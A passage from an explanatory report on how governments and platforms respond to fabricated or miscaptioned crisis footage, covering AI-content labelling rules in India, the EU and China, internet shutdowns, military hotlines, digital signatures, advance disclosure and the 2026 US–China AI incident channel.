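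Officials are more likely to order a shutdown when they already expect trouble, which may account for some of the difference. Rydzak also studied protests in general, not crowds responding to a false report. A shutdown in the first hour of a rumour might still prevent an attack. But given his results, the burden of proof is on officials who say that shutdowns calm people.

A long internet shutdown can hide evidence of real violence. Manipur's state government suspended mobile internet on 3 May 2023, the day the clashes began. Someone filmed an assault on Kuki women the next day, but the video did not reach the public until 19 July, when most of the state was still offline. Police made their first arrest on 20 July, although they had received a complaint in May. The shutdown did not prevent the attack and probably helped keep the video from the public for eleven weeks, though fear may also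 have stopped people from sharing it.

### The rules in India, the EU and China

| | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older generators | 1 September 2025 |
| Generators | Must try to prevent deceptive depictions of events, and label other realistic output | Must put a machine-readable mark in their output | Must add hidden labels, and in many cases visible ones |
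| Platforms | Large ones must ask uploaders about AI, check the answers and add labels | No duty under these rules if they only host a post | Must look for hidden labels and warn viewers |
| People who post | Must tell large platforms if a clip is AI-made | Must label deepfakes, except in personal, non-professional use | Must declare AI-made content |
| Deadline for removal | Three hours after an official order | None in these rules | None in these rules |

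India's rules come closest to naming fabricated flashpoints. Guidance from the electronics ministry, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), lists fake recordings of riots and attacks among the material that companies must try to prevent. Platforms must remove content within three hours of an order from a court or senior official, down from 36 hours. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) reports a two-hour limit for impersonation, so a forged voice message might come down sooner. Companies that fail to comply can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post.

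WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that this threat encourages platforms to delete posts before checking them. The rules rely on detectors that make mistakes, but they don't require platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or to let them appeal. A platform could remove a genuine video of police standing by during a massacre because an official called it synthetic.

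India had already shown that this power can suppress true reports. In May 2025 the government ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts in India. It also blocked the news site The Wire for about a day, until the site took down an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made Indian jet. Weeks later, India confirmed that it had lost aircraft.

The EU's rules depend mainly on marks and labels. The rules exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), so a resident who makes a fake fire video at home and posts it may have no duty to label it. Companies don't have to mark content made before 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, 2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply, but signing it is voluntary. A separate EU law requires platforms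 to remove terrorist content within an hour of being ordered to, but a false report of a fire would not normally qualify unless the post also incited an attack.

China relies most on labels attached to the file. Under the rules, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform labels a post as AI-made if it finds a hidden label, as possibly AI-made if only the user says so, and as suspected if it notices other traces. AI generation services may supply files without a visible label to users who ask and accept responsibility, but must keep records for at least six months. Platforms don't have to search for unmarked fakes. Yu Yonghe, the official in charge of the system, explains in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the regulator wanted to keep costs down for smaller sites.

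Yu writes that by early 2026, Chinese generators had labelled more than 150 billion items and platforms had added warnings to more than 220 million. He says this has left less room for false information, but the counts can't show that, because they include a great many harmless pictures and leave out every fake that was missed. A correct label also doesn't make a false claim harmless, as the Chongqing bridge video showed.

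### The first hour

Only automatic measures are likely to take effect within the first hour. An AI generator could block the request for the clip, or a platform could detect a hidden label during upload and warn viewers within seconds. Both depend on the forger using a company's service, and the second also requires the forger to leave the label in place. Neither would catch a real video from six years ago with a false caption, because it contains nothing synthetic. WhatsApp's forwarding limit would still slow that video's spread, because the limit applies regardless of content.

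Most of these rules also can't be applied to private chats. WhatsApp can't check a clip before delivering it because messages are encrypted so that only the people in a chat can read them. An official can order a public post removed, but copies will remain on thousands of phones.

Suppose a police officer in the border town sees the clip on a public page at 12:30 a.m. and persuades a senior official to sign an order by 1 a.m. Under India's rules, the platform would then have until 4 a.m. to remove it.

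## Hotlines and public warnings between governments

If the government across the border had a direct line to the army, it could ask about the clip of soldiers shooting people beside the shrine and perhaps get an answer within minutes. A hotline is a connection that two governments set up before a crisis. It quickly carries a question or a denial to someone who can act on it and lets that person confirm who sent it, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

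Hotlines are the best-known kind of confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) mentions another kind, inviting foreign observers to a military exercise that might otherwise look threatening.

### Why the first hotline used text

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the time they had drafted a reply, a second, tougher message had arrived. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

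The link began as a set of teleprinters, machines that print messages typed at the other end of a cable, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Text lets advisers study the exact words before anyone replies, whereas on a live call an interpreter can get a word wrong or a tired leader can say something in anger. Operators scrambled each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. The embassies delivered copies of the tapes beforehand, and an outsider without the right one could have sent only gibberish.

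The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel had attacked by mistake and that American planes were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have seen planes leaving an aircraft carrier and concluded that the United States was joining the war.

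In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which still operate around the clock. People often cite them as a model for a channel about AI, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). The centres' staff mostly exchange notices in a fixed format, for example before a missile test. The Kremlin said it sent one about 30 minutes before Russia fired a new type of nuclear-capable missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The notice gave American officers a reason not to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

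Launch notices work because somebody has planned the launch. A government cannot send a notice about a massacre that a stranger will invent, so for fabricated footage it needs a hotline that people can use to ask questions.

### The line between two armies

India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971. It connects the two armies' directors general of military operations, whose offices normally speak every week.

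On 10 May 2025, after American diplomats had pressed both governments to stop fighting, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 pm Indian time. They agreed to cease fire from 5 pm. They could agree that quickly because both men could pass orders straight to the troops. Each country accused the other of breaking the ceasefire that night, but it held well enough for the two directors to talk again two days later.

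The same line had achieved nothing earlier that week. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had contacted his counterpart to explain India's first strikes, but was brusquely refused and warned of a severe response. Calls on the line probably didn't persuade anyone to stop, but they may have ended the fighting several hours sooner once both governments could claim success at home.

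India and Pakistan had a better opportunity to use their hotline in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in farmland more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India admitted the accident publicly two days later, and Pakistani officials complained that nobody had used the hotline to tell them. A call in the first few minutes could have explained a real missile that looked like an attack. Pakistan chose not to retaliate, but it had to decide without an explanation.

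### Calls that failed

Some calls fail because the other government chooses not to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Refusing can express anger. Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, since American commanders might take more risks near China if they expect a phone call to sort out any collision. The argument has some force, but it applies less to fabricated footage, because a forger can invent a collision even if neither side has taken a risk.

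In other cases a government receives a warning but doesn't pass it on to the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it planned to launch in January 1995, but the news never reached the Russian radar crew. The crew reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. It soon became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended.

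The officer who answers may also lack authority over the people doing the shooting. In February 2018, American commanders in Syria used a hotline to ask the Russian military about a force advancing on their position. The Russians said it wasn't theirs. American aircraft then killed many of the attackers, including mercenaries from Wagner, a Russian private military company. Either the officers on the line didn't control Wagner or they didn't want to admit that Russians were there. If a militia had attacked the shrine, the army across the border might give the same answer and be telling the truth.

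A denial that reaches the right person can also fail, because it may be a lie. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured President John F. Kennedy that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, two days after Kennedy learned about the missile sites there.

Suppose innocent governments deny an accusation 99% of the time and guilty ones 90% of the time. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is guilty, a denial should lower that estimate only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. An offer to let foreign diplomats visit the shrine that morning would be much stronger evidence of innocence. If 80% of innocent governments and only 10% of guilty ones would make the offer, it should lower the estimate from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%.

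### Proving who is calling

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in Mumbai, a man rang Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then phoned the real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, who said he had not made the call. Pakistani officials insisted that they had checked the caller's identity and that the caller ID showed a number belonging to India's foreign ministry.

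The hoaxer did this without AI. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to several people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts were crude and had failed. A more convincing imitation might do more damage during a crisis as tense as that of November 2008.

The simplest defence is to hang up and call back on a number obtained before the crisis. A forger can fake the number that appears on a screen, but usually can't answer a call to the real one. Rice's call served much the same purpose, through a third country. Calling back takes a few minutes, and it fails if the real minister is on a plane or if the forger has also broken into the ministry's phone system.

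For written messages, a digital signature is quicker. The sender has a secret number and gives the other side two public ones. Suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3 and the secret one is 7. A program reduces the message to a short code, say 4. The sender works out 4⁷, which is 16,384, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The receiver works out 16³, which is 4,096, divides it by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message's code. If a forger had changed the message so that its code was 5, the remainder wouldn't match the code. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can easily work out the secret number from the public ones.

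The two sides should exchange their public keys in person, since a forger could otherwise substitute others. Each message also needs a date and a serial number. Without them, someone could record a genuine order to prepare for an attack and resend it a year later.

A signed message, like a signed photograph, can still mislead. Someone could steal the signing key, or use a cloned voice to trick a duty officer into signing a false message. To prevent that kind of trick, a government could require two officers to sign, or require the duty officer to call back before signing anything ordered by phone.

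### The American warning of February 2022

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials said that Russia was preparing a video of a staged Ukrainian attack to use as a reason for war. They said it would show corpses, actors playing mourners, wrecked buildings and equipment made to look Ukrainian or Western. This was advance disclosure, a public warning issued before a fabrication appears.

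The officials described the plan in some detail but released no footage, intercepted messages or documents. At the State Department, the journalist Matt Lee repeatedly asked for evidence and brought up the false claims the US had made about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied that the government had to protect its sources. The explanation is reasonable, but a government that had invented the plot could have given it too.

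No video matching the whole description is known to have appeared, but some smaller fabrications did. On 18 February, leaders of Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation in videos whose metadata dated them to two days earlier. On 22 February, two days before Russia invaded, the separatists blamed Ukraine for a roadside bombing. The investigative group Bellingcat consulted forensic experts, who said cuts in one victim's skull looked like autopsy cuts. If so, someone had placed a corpse at the scene, which is close to part of what the Americans had predicted.

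The warning didn't prevent the war, but it may have stopped the video. Russia could have cancelled the video because the warning had spoiled it, decided that it didn't need one, or never planned one. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Officials who saw the original intelligence may know more, and Russian records could one day settle the question.

The effect on audiences is just as hard to measure. Western governments had watched Russian troops gather for months and then cross the border, so their agreement on heavy sanctions within days of the invasion is weak evidence that advance disclosure worked, although its supporters could credit it. Few of those governments would have believed a staged video anyway. The warning had less chance of reaching Russians who relied on state television. A better test would compare how similar people respond to the same fabrication with and without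 a prior warning.

Advance disclosure can also make people doubt real footage. If Ukrainian shelling had killed a group of civilians that week, many people would have dismissed the footage as the film they had heard about. A government that often warns of fakes can create a liar's dividend for someone else. It can also warn only about plots it has discovered, so advance disclosure doesn't help against an honest mistake or a lone forger whom no intelligence agency is watching.

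### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

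The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology. The White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it AI. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but a disagreement over what counts as an incident could matter a great deal during an emergency.

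On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. On 18 November, Al-Sayed still described setting up the channel as something the two leaders might discuss that week.

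No published description of the channel mentions fabricated footage. A clip made with a Chinese company's generator might count as an incident involving a Chinese model, but somebody would first have to identify the generator. Old footage with a false caption involves no model, so the channel would not cover it even if it caused the same panic.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the experts who argued for a channel feared an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation. Leaders could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. These dangers differ from fabricated footage, but a false report of a sunken warship would raise a similar question.

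A separate agreement from the same summit fits the problem better. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An officer could use a military line to ask whether a ship was still afloat without first proving that a clip was AI-made. The Chinese statement gave few details, and the main uncertainty after the refused call of 2023 is whether anyone would answer.

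After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule could stop a machine from firing because of a false report, but a person who believes the report can still give the order.

### Proposals for disputed footage

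What these measures can achieve depends on whether a government has made a sincere error or wants a pretext.

| Measure | Sincere error | Deliberate pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Can correct it within minutes, if the other side answers and offers something to check | The caller ignores the answer, or uses the line to repeat the accusation |
| Call-back and signatures | Expose a forged call or order | Don't help, because the planners already know what is false |
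| Advance disclosure | Doesn't help, because nobody planned the error | Can prepare allies and the public, if someone discovers the plan |
| Joint examination | Can settle many disputes, but usually takes days | Makes refusal costly for a government that needs allies |
| Shared provenance standards | Help people recognise genuine official statements | Planners can use unmarked files or stage a real scene |
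| A pledge not to forge orders | Reduces forgeries by governments that keep it, but not by anyone else | Depends on the restraint of the government that is planning to lie |

The simplest proposal is to add a contact for disputed footage to the directory of national contacts for cyber incidents that the United Nations has run since 2024. This contact would be of little use if they had to wait until morning for permission to speak. It would also help if one person had access to both the army and the foreign ministry because, as Wan points out, ministries in the same government may judge an event differently. Governments could make regular test calls to check that the number still works.

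In a joint examination, experts from both sides, or from a country both trust, would study the original file and visit the place it shows. A case from 2022 is a useful guide. On 23 October, Russia's defence minister phoned several Western counterparts and said Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim as a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to the sites Russia had named, and on 3 November the agency said they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

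The inspection gave other governments better evidence than Ukraine's word, but it took 11 days and didn't persuade Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. A diplomat could see in five minutes whether the shrine had burned, but working out who shot people beside it would be harder. Each side might also hold back its best evidence, such as a satellite image or an intercepted call, to avoid revealing how it spies on the other.

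Shoker and colleagues list provenance data and watermarks among their confidence-building measures. The most practical use for governments is to sign their own statements. If a president's office signed every official video, an unsigned declaration of war would look suspicious. Signatures wouldn't help with a fabricated leak, because even a real secret recording of a president approving an invasion would be unsigned.

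The most ambitious proposal is for governments to promise not to forge the orders of each other's leaders. India and Pakistan have maintained a similar agreement for decades. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. But a forgery would be harder to detect and easier to deny than an air strike on a reactor, because a government could pass the forged order to a militia or an anonymous account and deny any part in it.

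Governments also find forgeries useful in war, so they may be reluctant to give them up. Byman and colleagues suggested a more modest step: having officials from several parts of a government weigh the risks before it uses a deepfake. One risk is that a government that wins a battle with a forged order may later need the soldiers it fooled to believe that a ceasefire is real.
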